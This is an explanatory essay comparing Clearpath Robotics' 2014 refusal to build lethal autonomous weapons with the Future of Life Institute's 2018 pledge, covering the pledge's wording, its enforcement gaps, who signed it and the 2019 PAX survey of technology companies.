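# Clearpath Robotics and the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

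## What had Clearpath promised before 2018?

In August 2014, the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics made its own promise, similar to the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge it later signed. The companies, organisations and individuals who sign the pledge promise to take no part in making, trading or using weapons that kill without a human decision. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit led by Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a large annual research meeting.

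### Terms and organisations

A lethal autonomous weapon, popularly called a "killer robot", selects and attacks people without a human making the final decision. Remotely piloted drones fall outside this definition because they have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must authorise each use of lethal force. FLI's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), also excluded systems that only defend against other weapons, on the ground that "lethal" implies killing a human.

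There is a middle case, the human "on the loop". A reader commenting on a blog post in The New Atlantis (2015), an American magazine about technology and society, explained that a robot with a human in the loop picks a target and fires only if someone presses "agree", while one with a human on the loop fires unless someone presses "cancel". People use these labels loosely, though. Human Rights Watch (2014) described the SGR-1, a Samsung sentry gun on South Korea's border with the North, as running in an "on-the-loop" setting, even though soldiers in a command centre decided whether it would fire, which the commenter's definition would count as a human in the loop.

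Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, a precedent campaigners often cite. They began informal talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The talks have not yet produced a treaty. The latest conference ended in November 2026 with two more years of discussion planned and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

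The governments do not share a settled definition either, according to *What are LAWS?* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). The office also says that weapons with simple autonomous functions, such as land mines, have existed for decades, and that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. The expert group's working description, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It applies even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or the weapon only destroys objects. It is much wider than FLI's definition, which requires a human victim.

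The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, is the main group outside government pressing for a ban. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, a group of academics) and others formed it in late 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. Clearpath opened its 2014 letter to the public by mentioning the campaign's launch, and declared its support for people who opposed killer robots.

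### The 2014 commitment

Clearpath was a five-year-old firm in Kitchener, Ontario, with 56 employees when it pledged in 2014 not to develop killer robots. Graduates of the University of Waterloo's mechatronics programme had founded it, and its name came from their first idea, a robot to clear minefields. By the time of the pledge, it was building unmanned vehicles for military and civilian customers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) named the Canadian Department of National Defence and the US Department of Defense among them, along with the Canadian Space Agency, Google and MIT.

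Ryan Gariepy, Clearpath's co-founder and chief technical officer, said the company had followed the issue of autonomous weapons since April 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on it. The decision began with the staff, who spent a Friday afternoon just before Christmas that year arguing about the weapons. An internal poll followed, and then Gariepy drafted a public statement, according to Robohub's *Clearpath’s public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014).

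Clearpath published that statement on 13 August 2014 as an open letter, with a press release. The promise itself appears only in the press release, where the company vouched "to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". In the open letter, Gariepy defined the weapon and argued that its development was "unwise, unethical, and should be banned on an international scale". He also said Clearpath would continue to supply autonomous systems to its military clients, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. Both texts are needed to establish what Clearpath committed to, because the letter defines the weapon the company refused to manufacture and describes the military work it would continue.

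Gariepy defined killer robots as systems in which a human does not make the final decision before a machine takes a potentially lethal action. He rejected two broader definitions, one covering any military machine and the other any machine that acts without human direction. A robot that drives itself across a battlefield carrying supplies is therefore acceptable under his definition.

ICRAC welcomed Clearpath the next day as the first entire company to take this position. *Canada's leading robot company rejects 'killer robots'* (Sharkey, 2014) noted that nearly 300 individual roboticists and computer professionals had already signed ICRAC's own call for a ban.

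### Gariepy's reasons

Gariepy opened the letter by warning that the technology could kill indiscriminately and spread fast, and he noted that early prototypes already existed. He then addressed the best-known opposing argument, made by Georgia Tech roboticist Ron Arkin, that properly built autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war more faithfully than human soldiers do. Gariepy granted part of this, writing that a computer would "possibly" be less likely to make rash decisions under the stress of fire.

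He made three arguments against that. A robot would lack the moral sense to step in when its orders were wrong or inhumane. Computers would not, in the foreseeable future, be able to judge whether a target was legitimate or whether force was proportionate. And owning such weapons would lead people to value human life less.

The reply about targets depends on the state of the technology, as Gariepy acknowledged with his qualifier, and a machine that could reliably tell a combatant from a civilian would largely answer it. ICRAC's scientists had been similarly careful, saying that there was no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons could identify targets accurately. Better sensors would not weaken the reply about orders, because a more accurate weapon would do more harm in the hands of someone ordering a massacre. The last reply is a prediction about people, which Gariepy offered as a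 belief, without evidence.

Gariepy also addressed his own industry, arguing that a ban would not hold back the rest of robotics because self-driving cars, robot caregivers and safer factories do not require anyone to develop killer robots first. This explains how he could call for closing off one line of research while Clearpath, whose whole business is autonomy, sold related technology.

In April 2015 he made a more technical case to delegates at a lunchtime event during the CCW's meeting in Geneva, The New Atlantis reported. He said that robotic systems generally involve a trade-off between capability and predictability, because the more flexible a machine is, the harder it is to know in advance what it will do. He worried that military needs would push autonomous weapons towards capability. As an example, he cited neural networks that had matched or beaten people at classifying objects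 in images but also made errors no person would make. They mistook uniform patterns for familiar things, and they misclassified pictures they had previously got right after someone made small, carefully engineered changes that the human eye could not detect.

In a later talk in Waterloo, which the local technology hub Communitech wrote up, Gariepy described a network at Clearpath's sister company OTTO Motors that occasionally identified other OTTO vehicles as household furniture. His point was that such systems fail differently from people, so an officer's sense of how a soldier might err is a poor guide to how a machine will.

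The remaining argument in Geneva was that the components of a killer robot were cheap, which implied that someone could produce the weapons in huge numbers. He had been blunter the previous October, when he told the magazine Fast Company that making such weapons was possible "right now, with parts I bought off the Internet". Robohub's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot* (2014) excerpted the interview.

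If that is true, it is a strong reason for a ban, but it gives little reason to expect much from a single company's refusal. Someone who wants to build a killer robot can do so without Clearpath if the parts are on open sale. Gariepy accepted this. "But we can't stop this on our own," he told the Waterloo audience, and he described photographs he had seen of Clearpath's own robots fitted with automatic weapons. The company had sold the robot to a university, which he believed had then lent it to a private firm. A promise about what Clearpath manufactured could not cover weapons that someone else added after the sale.

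### What it cost the company

In the letter, Gariepy wrote that Clearpath, as a supplier to militaries, had "more to lose than others might". On its website, the company also wrote of choosing "ethics over potential future revenue" (Clearpath Robotics, 2014). Paul Hannon, who ran Mines Action Canada, a member of the campaign, thought the risk was greater for a Canadian firm than for an American one, because so much research money comes from the United States and a principled stand might put off the partners who give Canadian firms access to it.

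The following year, Morley reported in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, an interview for Arms Control Today, that Clearpath now had a policy of accepting no work related to building robotics for lethal autonomous systems. This was broader than its 2014 promise not to manufacture them. Gariepy said the company was still working with the Canadian government and with the research arms of the US Navy, Army and Air Force. He expected that it "might have a partial loss in military contracts at some point", but named no contract it had already lost. He had been surprised by the amount of public support and by the reaction of engineers applying for jobs, many of whom brought the issue up themselves.

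The New Atlantis had doubted from the start that Clearpath was making a sacrifice. During the Cold War civilian industry relied partly on military spin-offs, but by 2015 technology was mostly moving from commercial research into weapons. A robotics firm therefore depended less on defence money than it once would have, and Clearpath had received a great deal of free publicity. Gariepy admitted in Geneva that the declaration had helped him recruit first-rate engineers who wanted to work with a clear conscience.

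The headcount lends this some support. Clearpath had 56 employees when it made the commitment, about 70 two months later, about 80 by the Geneva meeting and 100 by the time of the Arms Control Today interview. That growth is hard to reconcile with a serious loss of business, but it doesn't prove that the commitment paid for itself, since the firm might have grown faster without it. There would also be some lost orders that nobody, including Clearpath, can count. Gariepy said in Waterloo that military customers tend to "self-select": those who want to build autonomous weapons know that Clearpath would refuse them support and follow-up contracts, so they never call.

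Clearpath's small size and private ownership also helped. Robohub compared it with Samsung, which built the sentry gun in Korea, and iRobot, which sold battlefield robots as well as vacuum cleaners. Both were publicly traded and had more existing business at stake than Clearpath, which did not make the product it was giving up.

### Two appeals to governments

Over the next three years, a large part of the AI profession publicly opposed autonomous weapons. Gariepy signed both of the main documents, but neither contained a promise like Clearpath's.

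The first came out on 28 July 2015 at IJCAI in Buenos Aires. FLI hosted it, and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, was one of the organisers. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), more than 3,000 AI researchers and related professionals had signed by the launch, including Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking drew most of the press coverage.

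The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned of an arms race. It argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need rare and expensive materials, so once one major power pressed ahead, the others would follow. Mass production would then make the weapons cheap, and they would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signers wanted governments to prevent this with "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Clearpath's letter was not limited to offensive weapons.

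The signers promised nothing about their own work. The closest they came was to say that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", which describes a preference that anyone could later change. Tegmark told a reporter at the time that the experts were saying they wanted nothing to do with such weapons. Many of them may well have felt that way, but they had not signed a statement saying so.

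Walsh released the second appeal in Melbourne in August 2017, again at IJCAI, with the signatures of 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. A few days later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* put the total at 126 founders from 28 countries. Gariepy was the first to sign, which Clearpath publicized in its own press release (Clearpath Robotics, 2017). The university's announcement, published in Process Online as *World's top AI and robotics companies urge UN* (2017), called the letter the first joint stance on the issue by AI and robotics companies and noted that only Clearpath had formally called for a ban before.

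The founders had chosen the date deliberately. The CCW's new expert group was due to meet for the first time on 21 August, the day the conference opened, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions to the UN. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the signers regretted the delay, urged governments to redouble their efforts in November, and implored them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

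The founders did not say how. Morris (2017) pointed out in Fortune that weekend that the word "ban" appears nowhere in the letter, although the announcement released with it said the founders wanted one. The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons, so they offered the diplomats technical advice. A founder could sign the letter and take a contract for an autonomous weapon the following week without breaking any promise in it. Gariepy could not have done so, but only because of what Clearpath had published three years earlier.

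## What did the 2018 pledge commit its signatories to, and how close was it to Clearpath's promise?

Unlike the two open letters, the 2018 pledge included a promise by the signers about their own work. Toby Walsh, who had released the founders' letter the year before, helped the Future of Life Institute (FLI) organise it. Max Tegmark announced it in Stockholm that July, saying that AI leaders were "shifting from talk to action" and carrying out a policy that politicians had failed to adopt. FLI had evidently been collecting signatures for some weeks, since its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is dated 6 June and thousands of people had signed by the launch.

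Clearpath had acted alone against lethal autonomous weapons four years before the 2018 pledge. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Conn called the pledge the first time that AI leaders had taken "concrete action" against the weapons, which may be true of them as a group. The company signed as "Clearpath Robotics/OTTO Motors", OTTO being its industrial division, and is fourth among the organisations on the institute's list, after Google DeepMind and two academic research centres. Gariepy also signed in his own name, so the pledge would still apply to him if he left the company.

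His statement in the release was mostly about security. He called the spread of lethal autonomous weapons "a clear and present danger to the citizens of every country" and said that no nation, however powerful, would be safe. He added that many other developers of autonomous systems shared Clearpath's concerns. He hoped governments would put their effort into machines that improve people's health, safety and productivity, rather than ones "whose sole use is the deployment of lethal force".

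In 2014 Gariepy had written mainly about what a robot cannot judge. The appeal to national self-interest may be better suited to winning a treaty. Two weeks after the launch, the Future of Life Institute released a podcast, *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), in which Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, said that great powers worried about strategic advantage had driven most attempts to ban weapons. He doubted that humanitarian criticism would move them.

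### The text, clause by clause

The signatories begin by asking citizens, policymakers and leaders to "distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI" in military systems. They therefore accept some military uses as legitimate, though they list none. Walsh gave examples in the podcast: clearing minefields, logistics, humanitarian aid, and sifting battlefield information to tell combatants from civilians. The signatories reject handing a machine the decision to take a human life.

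Their moral argument is that machines should not make such decisions when "others – or nobody – will be culpable". Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, explained in the podcast that prosecutors generally have to prove intent to convict a commander of a war crime, and that this is usually the hardest part of the case. A commander who sends out a machine without knowing exactly what it will do can hide a criminal intention behind it, and no court can imprison the machine. Asaro concluded that autonomous weapons would make war crimes easier to commit and harder to prosecute.

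A legislature could try to close this gap by holding the commander responsible for whatever the machine does, much as the owner of an escaped tiger is responsible for the damage it causes. The word "others" in the pledge covers this arrangement, because the commander would take the blame for a decision that he or she had not made. Whether that is unjust is debatable, since people already accept strict liability for tigers, and a commander who knew the rule could decline to launch the weapon.

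The signatories' other argument, which they call "pragmatic", is that autonomous weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual" because they take away "the risk, attributability, and difficulty of taking human lives". They consider the weapons especially dangerous when linked to surveillance and data systems. Walsh explained that a country that shot down an autonomous drone might find nothing inside to show who had launched it, and would have no radio signal to trace to an operator, so the attacker could deny responsibility. He had told South Koreans that such weapons would make their country less safe, since North Korea could get them much more easily than it had got nuclear weapons, and an attack might escalate into nuclear war.

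The signatories add that a single group could too easily start an arms race, which the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to manage. They think this distinguishes autonomous weapons from nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Tegmark's remark at the launch is slightly at odds with this distinction. He said autonomous weapons are as disgusting and destabilising as bioweapons and should be treated the same way. If the signatories are right about the missing tools, copying the treaty on biological weapons would not be enough.

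The signatories then ask governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons". The word "ban" appears only in a note below the pledge, where FLI lists 30 countries that had endorsed a ban independently.

Because such laws do not currently exist, the signatories promise, as a stopgap, that they will not take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, or "support" any of these activities. They do not say what would happen to the promise if governments passed a weak law that permitted some of these things. The natural reading is that they would keep to their own higher standard, but a company looking for a way out could read the promise differently.

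"Support" is the broadest and least definite word in the promise. A company can support a weapon by investing in its manufacturer, licensing a patent or giving advice. Lucy Suchman, a Lancaster University professor who signed the pledge, took a demanding view of her duties. Common Dreams (2018) reported that she would track what others did with her technologies, speak out against using them to automate target recognition, and refuse to advise or help directly.

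On Suchman's view, Clearpath would remain responsible for its robots after selling them, and would have to follow up cases like the armed robot in the photographs Gariepy described to his Waterloo audience. The pledge does not require this. Asaro said that Clearpath's engineers supported the international campaign partly to keep governments from acquiring the company's robots and arming them. A supplier has limited power over its products after selling them, so it makes sense that the engineers looked to governments for help.

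### Exclusions outside the pledge

The signatories renounced weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". The pledge does not define these weapons further. Only Conn's press release excludes remotely piloted drones and defences against other weapons. The signatories did not sign that release, so it is doubtful that the exclusions are part of what they promised.

This matters for weapons that already exist. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that searches an area for radar signals and attacks their source. Scharre pointed out that it does not look for people, although someone standing beside the radar would probably die. The pledge's wording covers the Harpy because it selects and engages targets without human intervention. Conn, however, defined the weapons as ones that can "identify, target, and kill a person", and the Harpy identifies only radars. Clearpath's 2014 definition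 would also cover the Harpy, because the test is whether the machine's action is "potentially lethal", regardless of what it targets.

### Compared with the 2014 commitment

| | Clearpath, 2014 | The pledge, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the weapon | No human makes the final decision before a "potentially lethal action" | Selects and engages targets "without human intervention" |
| Forbidden acts | Manufacture | Taking part in, or supporting, development, manufacture, trade or use |
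| Other military work | Continues, especially logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue | Some uses acceptable, with no examples |
| Main reasons | Robots cannot judge orders, targets or proportionality; their owners would value life less | Nobody properly culpable; instability and an arms race; oppression |
| Request to governments | An international ban | International norms, regulations and laws |
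| Who makes the promise | One company | Every organisation and individual that signs |
| Outside enforcement | None | None |

The pledge forbids much more than Clearpath's 2014 press release did. A company that bought and resold autonomous weapons would break the pledge but not the letter of Clearpath's promise, because it manufactured nothing. Clearpath was clearer, however, about the military business it meant to keep, which its customers and staff presumably needed to know.

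The pledge changed less for Clearpath than it appears from the table. By 2015 the company already had a policy of refusing any work related to lethal autonomous weapons, as described in Morley's interview. Its views had also been broader than its promise from the beginning. Gariepy told Robohub in 2014 that "not only do we not build them, we don't believe anybody should build them". By signing the pledge, Clearpath publicly promised for the first time not to trade, use or support these weapons, but there is no sign that it had to give up any work to do so.

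The two texts are similar enough that FLI's drafters may have borrowed from Clearpath. They had the opportunity, since Gariepy had been the first to sign Walsh's letter in 2017, and Clearpath Robotics (2017) had recalled his 2014 letter when it announced his signature. But FLI did not credit the 2014 letter. In the release, Conn described Gariepy as a longtime opponent of the weapons without mentioning it, and the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) names Clearpath only in the list of signatories.

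The pledge's wording also suggests sources other than Clearpath. In 2014 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was calling for a ban on "the development, production, and use" of the weapons, as quoted in Vice's *A Military Robotics Company Says Killer Robots Are a Bad Idea*. The pledge's list is much closer to that phrase than to Clearpath's single verb, "manufacture". The warning about an arms race had already appeared in FLI's 2015 open letter. The pledge also omits Gariepy's most distinctive argument, that a robot would not step in against an inhumane order. Most likely, both texts drew on the same campaign. Clearpath showed that a company could make such a promise, but there is no evidence that its letter served as a draft for the pledge.

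### Three cases from 2015

In Geneva in April 2015, a correspondent for The New Atlantis asked Gariepy whether Clearpath would work on a client's autonomous tank if the job involved only navigation, to keep the tank from running people over, and not the fire controls. Gariepy refused at once: "You just admitted it's a lethal autonomous weapon, so I won't work on it."

The 2014 promise did not strictly require that answer, because Clearpath had promised only not to manufacture weaponised robots, and navigation software is not one. The pledge would rule out writing the software, because that would be participating in the weapon's development. But if the tank only drove itself and a human gunner decided when to shoot, it would fall outside both definitions.

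The correspondent then asked about a drone that patrols someone's estate with a taser. Clearpath's definition is stricter here, because a taser can occasionally kill, so using one is arguably a "potentially lethal action". The pledge's signatories renounced lethal weapons, which probably do not include a device meant to stun. Neither text is limited to armies or war, so a private estate is not exempt. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said in FLI's podcast that the campaign wanted human control over force, "lethal or otherwise", which would rule out the drone.

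The last case was a missile. Suppose Clearpath owned the patent on an algorithm, and a client wanted to use it to divert the missile whenever it detected a human being. The algorithm could only save lives. If a person had chosen the missile's target, neither promise would prevent Clearpath from licensing the patent. If the missile chose its own targets, licensing the patent would count as support under the pledge's wording. But a missile that turns away from people hardly fits the definition in FLI's press release, which described a weapon built to "identify, target, and kill a person", so a signatory could reach opposite answers from the two documents.

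Gariepy would not answer on the taser or the missile. "I don't want to think about all that. I have a business to run," he said. To the people who debate such details, he added, "You guys think about it, and tell me what to do." He saw an advantage in being a private entrepreneur, because he did not have to make policy in advance. "I can change my mind, or decide as the situation arises," he said. He still wanted a law, which would take that freedom away, so that he would not have to work out such cases himself.

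This was candid of him, and it shows a weakness in any such promise. Gariepy both made the promise and was the only judge of what it meant. The pledge's broader verbs settle the question of the tank, but he would still have had to decide about the taser and the missile on his own.

### Scharre's objection

Scharre made a similar criticism on the day of the launch. He told The Verge, in an article reprinted by MacSurfer (2018), that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise, and that at least 30 countries had supervised autonomous weapons for defence against rockets and missiles. "The real debate is in the middle space," he said, and he called the press release "somewhat ambiguous" about it. That criticism applies more strongly to the pledge itself, which lacks the release's exclusions.

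Scharre said in the podcast that he had helped to write Pentagon guidance on what weapons developers could build, and had found it hard to turn a principle such as "humans should decide the targets" into technical limits. Suppose a soldier sees a tank and fires a missile that uses radar to find it. If the missile can search one square kilometre for one minute, the soldier still controls what it hits. If it can search for eight hours over a thousand kilometres, it is a different kind of weapon. Scharre compared the first to a police dog sent after a suspect and the second to a mad dog roaming the streets. The limit has to fall somewhere between them, and he thought it would vary with the target and the surroundings, so a rule for tanks in a city would not suit submarines.

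Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group that signed the pledge, also pointed out that a person who presses a button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, is formally in the loop but does not really control anything. Clearpath's definition and the pledge's would both seem to permit such a weapon. Gariepy had set an even weaker standard in his interview with Morley, when he asked for "an element of human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Moyes's phrase "meaningful human control" was an attempt to fix this problem, but the pledge does not use it.

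Part of the objection has an answer. A weapons developer needs to know how many minutes of searching are allowed, but someone who only wants to stay out of the business can turn down the doubtful jobs along with the clear ones, as Gariepy did with the tank. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch also pointed out that treaty negotiators generally settle the detailed definition last, so it would be odd to demand one from a pledge. As for the governments that supposedly agreed already, Scharre himself said that American defence leaders often qualify their intention to keep a human in the loop by adding that other countries might force them to remove the human too, a condition the signatories did not attach.

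But turning down doubtful jobs works only for companies that can do without the money. A signatory that badly wanted a defence contract could interpret the middle ground in its own favour, and nothing in the pledge would clearly prove it wrong. Scharre's historical examples suggest that this ambiguity matters. He concluded that restraint lasts longer when the line is clear. In the Second World War, the European powers had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield against one another. Their restraint over bombing cities, however, broke down after a German aircraft bombed central London by mistake and Churchill retaliated against Berlin.

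### Nobody to enforce it

The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it and has no provision for monitoring, withdrawal or a change in a company's ownership. The Outline's *AI developers promise they won’t automate murder, with one notable exception* argued at the time that FLI had no means of enforcing the promise, that a company that broke it would at worst look bad, and that a large Pentagon contract might be worth that. FLI also does not seem to have checked the signatures very closely, since its list of organisations includes two companies twice and one entry that reads only "founder".

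No outside body enforced Clearpath's 2014 commitment, but the company's 56 employees had debated and voted on it, and they would probably have noticed if the company had started building such weapons. Employees of small signatories may also have been able to notice a breach. In a large organisation, the person who signs may know little about what other departments are selling.

Pressure from outsiders can sometimes work. A few months before the pledge's launch, Walsh organised a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that planned to open an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. More than 50 researchers joined, and within a week KAIST promised to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", according to the Future of Life Institute. But the boycotters knew whom to target because they had learned of the laboratory in advance. To put the same pressure on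 a company that broke the pledge, someone would first have to discover the breach, and the pledge doesn't make anyone responsible for doing that.

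## How many companies did the refusal reach?

Conn reported that over 160 companies and other organisations from 36 countries, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries, had signed the pledge when Tegmark announced it in July 2018. The University of New South Wales, where Walsh worked, gave the figure as 150 companies in its release. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, signed that summer and reported in August that over 230 organisations and 3,000 individuals had joined. A year later the totals had risen only slightly, to over 240 organisations and 3,200 individuals.

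The Future of Life Institute now gives a total of 5,218 signatures for organisations and individuals combined. It lists 262 organisations, so almost nine in ten of them must have signed within weeks of the launch. Individuals kept signing over the following years, but few organisations did.

"Organisations" also covers much more than "companies", and some of the press missed the difference. Conn had written of "AI-related companies and organizations". Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reported "160 AI-related companies". RCR Wireless' *Tesla and DeepMind among 160 AI firms to sign pledge* counted Tesla as a signatory in its headline, although its text mentioned only Tesla's founders.

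### Sorting the list

FLI did not group its list by type. The table below does so using the organisations' names and, for well-known organisations, their line of business. It leaves out the second entries for Rushboard Technologies and Neuron Soundware, leaving a total of 260.

| Kind of organisation | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, drone and AI firms | 67 | Clearpath, Google DeepMind, Shadow Robot Company |
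| Other firms | 89 | Solarcentury, Thinkers50, Arshia Architects |
| Investors and start-up funders | 8 | Vy Capital, Beyond Ventures |
| Universities, laboratories and research institutes | 22 | University College London, Vector Institute |
| Professional and trade societies | 16 | European Association for AI, Silicon Valley Robotics |
| Campaign, charitable, political and religious groups | 46 | Article 36, California Transhumanist Party, Sisters of St. Francis |
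| Unclear | 12 | "Journal", "founder", "lzerobzero" |

The numbers are approximate. Many of the firms are tiny, and sometimes the name is the only clue to what a firm does, so someone else sorting the same list would probably put a dozen or two entries in different rows. WeRobotics, for instance, is a charity, despite its name. One of the unclear entries, "Udhyog Aadhaar MSME", is the name of an Indian scheme for registering small businesses. Some bodies are listed alongside their parent organisations. The Brazilian Computer Society and its robotics council both signed, as did Universidade NOVA de Lisboa and its computer science laboratory. The list also includes FLI itself.

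The 67 robot and AI firms make up about a quarter of the entries, and no reasonable way of sorting would make them a majority. Only about 20 of them work mainly on robots or drones. Perhaps 160 businesses joined the refusal in all, more than half of them in other fields, such as solar power, architecture and management consulting.

The order of the list may also show when the industry lost interest. FLI put some prominent names at the top, but the rest seem to be listed roughly in the order they signed. If so, most of the robot and AI firms signed early. Sixty of them are among the first 160 entries, and only seven are among the hundred or so that follow, which include most of the campaign groups and small businesses in other fields. After the launch, the pledge would therefore have spread mainly to organisations that were never likely to build a weapon.

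Those signatures were still useful for putting pressure on governments. UNA-UK said it had pledged "to seek a ban", and hoped that campaigners, academics and businesses together would stigmatise the weapons and push governments to act. An order of nuns can add to that pressure as well as a robotics company can. For such groups the pledge was in effect an appeal to governments, like the open letters of 2015 and 2017, because they would not have done the work they promised to avoid anyway.

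### Signatories that could have built the weapons

Clearpath is the signatory that most clearly had work to refuse, because it made unmanned vehicles and had military customers. Google DeepMind had no comparable military business, but it was among the strongest AI laboratories in the world, and its methods could have been useful to almost any weapons programme.

Beyond these two, several signatories worked on related technology. Everdrone flies drones, Blueye Robotics makes underwater ones, Matroid and EDGE3 Technologies develop software that interprets images, and PickNik Robotics programs robot arms. A few more, such as Grupa Marcova Polska Defence and Deep Defence, have names that suggest security work. A generous count of signatories in relevant fields would come to a few dozen firms, most of them small.

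How much a firm's size matters depends on the danger being considered. Gariepy had said that anyone could make a killer robot with parts bought online, and if so, even a start-up's refusal removes a possible maker. But an army that wants thousands of dependable weapons usually buys them from a large contractor with factories, security clearances and years of testing. No contractor of that kind signed the pledge. The absent companies include Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, BAE Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harpy.

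The biggest technology companies did not sign either, including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung, as well as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in China. Google did not sign, although its subsidiary DeepMind did. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, signed as an individual, as did at least 20 other Google employees outside DeepMind. They pledged not to work on lethal autonomous weapons themselves, but Google could have given the work to other staff without breaking any promise.

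Elon Musk also signed as an individual, with his posts at SpaceX and Tesla after his name, and neither company joined him. (The TeslaVision Corporation on the list is a different business.) His companies' later military work has made the distinction between a personal and a company signature more important than it seemed at the time. A chief executive who promises not to "support" such weapons could hardly approve a contract for them in good faith, but the company is free to take one under the next chief executive. Gariepy avoided this gap by signing once for himself and once for Clearpath.

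Some signatories went further than the pledge required. Lucid.ai, an AI company, said it would not allow any technology it created to be used for "weaponry", with or without a human in control. FLI published this statement with other signatories' reasons in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), a page prepared for the launch.

### The PAX survey

Companies that didn't sign the pledge may have had many reasons, or may never have heard of it, so a count of signatures doesn't show what they thought. PAX, a Dutch peace group, asked companies directly. In August 2019 it published *Don't be evil?*, a survey of 50 technology companies in 12 countries. The companies worked on AI software, computer hardware, pattern recognition, drones or ground robots, or belonged to what PAX called "big tech".

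PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* graded companies on whether they were developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether they worked on relevant military projects, and whether they had committed not to contribute to the weapons. It rated seven companies "best practice", 22 "medium concern" and 21 "high concern". The last group included Amazon, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir. Frank Slijper, the lead author, asked why "companies like Microsoft and Amazon" were "not denying" that they were developing such weapons.

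None of the 50 companies that PAX considered most relevant to autonomous weapons appears under its own name on the pledge's list of organisations, so the pledge had reached none of them directly a year after its launch. The nearest overlap is Google, through DeepMind. Even the seven companies that PAX praised had not signed: Google, SoftBank, Animal Dynamics, Arbe Robotics, General Robotics, Hivemapper and VisionLabs.

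PAX chose companies for their relevant technology rather than at random, and many already worked for armed forces, so the result does not show that only 14 per cent of technology firms had a good policy. PAX also did not grade Clearpath, which had military customers and had publicly refused to build lethal autonomous weapons. Including it would have put at least one company on both lists.

The grades depended partly on whether a company answered a questionnaire. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Report*, a summary of the survey, a company with relevant military work was graded "high concern" if it did not reply, but could move to "medium concern" by replying that it was not working on autonomous weapons. IBM did this by answering that it was not currently developing them, which did not rule out doing so later. A company with no known military projects could also be graded "medium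 concern" if it did not reply. A "high concern" grade therefore did not mean that PAX had found a company building autonomous weapons. The evidence against the Chinese firm Yitu, for example, was that the police used its facial recognition software.

The best grade also covered very different commitments. VisionLabs, a Russian company, said its contracts forbade any military use of its technology and that it monitored what its partners built. SoftBank, the Japanese group that then owned Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and did not intend to develop technology for military purposes. General Robotics, an Israeli defence firm, makes Dogo, an armed, remotely controlled combat robot on tracks. Its chief executive opposed lethal weapons that lacked a "human final active decision", which is close to Clearpath's definition. A company can therefore make remotely controlled armed robots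 while refusing to make lethal autonomous weapons, and the pledge would permit that too.

Hivemapper's grade looks too generous. Its founder told PAX that "we absolutely want to see a world where humans are in control" of lethal decisions, but a company could want that and still sell mapping software to anyone. The founder had also signed FLI's 2015 open letter. The heads of two "medium concern" firms, Dibotics and Neurala, had signed the 2017 founders' letter, and Neurala was selling software that identified targets for military drones. Signing did not conflict with either firm's business, because the letter only asked the UN to act.

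Still, PAX got answers that FLI's open invitation had not. Arbe Robotics told PAX that it "will sign agreements with customers" confirming that they were not using its technology for military purposes. Alex Caccia, head of the British drone maker Animal Dynamics, replied that his company would not weaponise its products. PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* also quoted Caccia as saying that it was "futile" to halt the technical development of autonomy, but urgent to legislate against its harmful uses. Companies may find it harder to ignore a letter addressed to them, with a published grade to follow, than a web page that anyone can sign.

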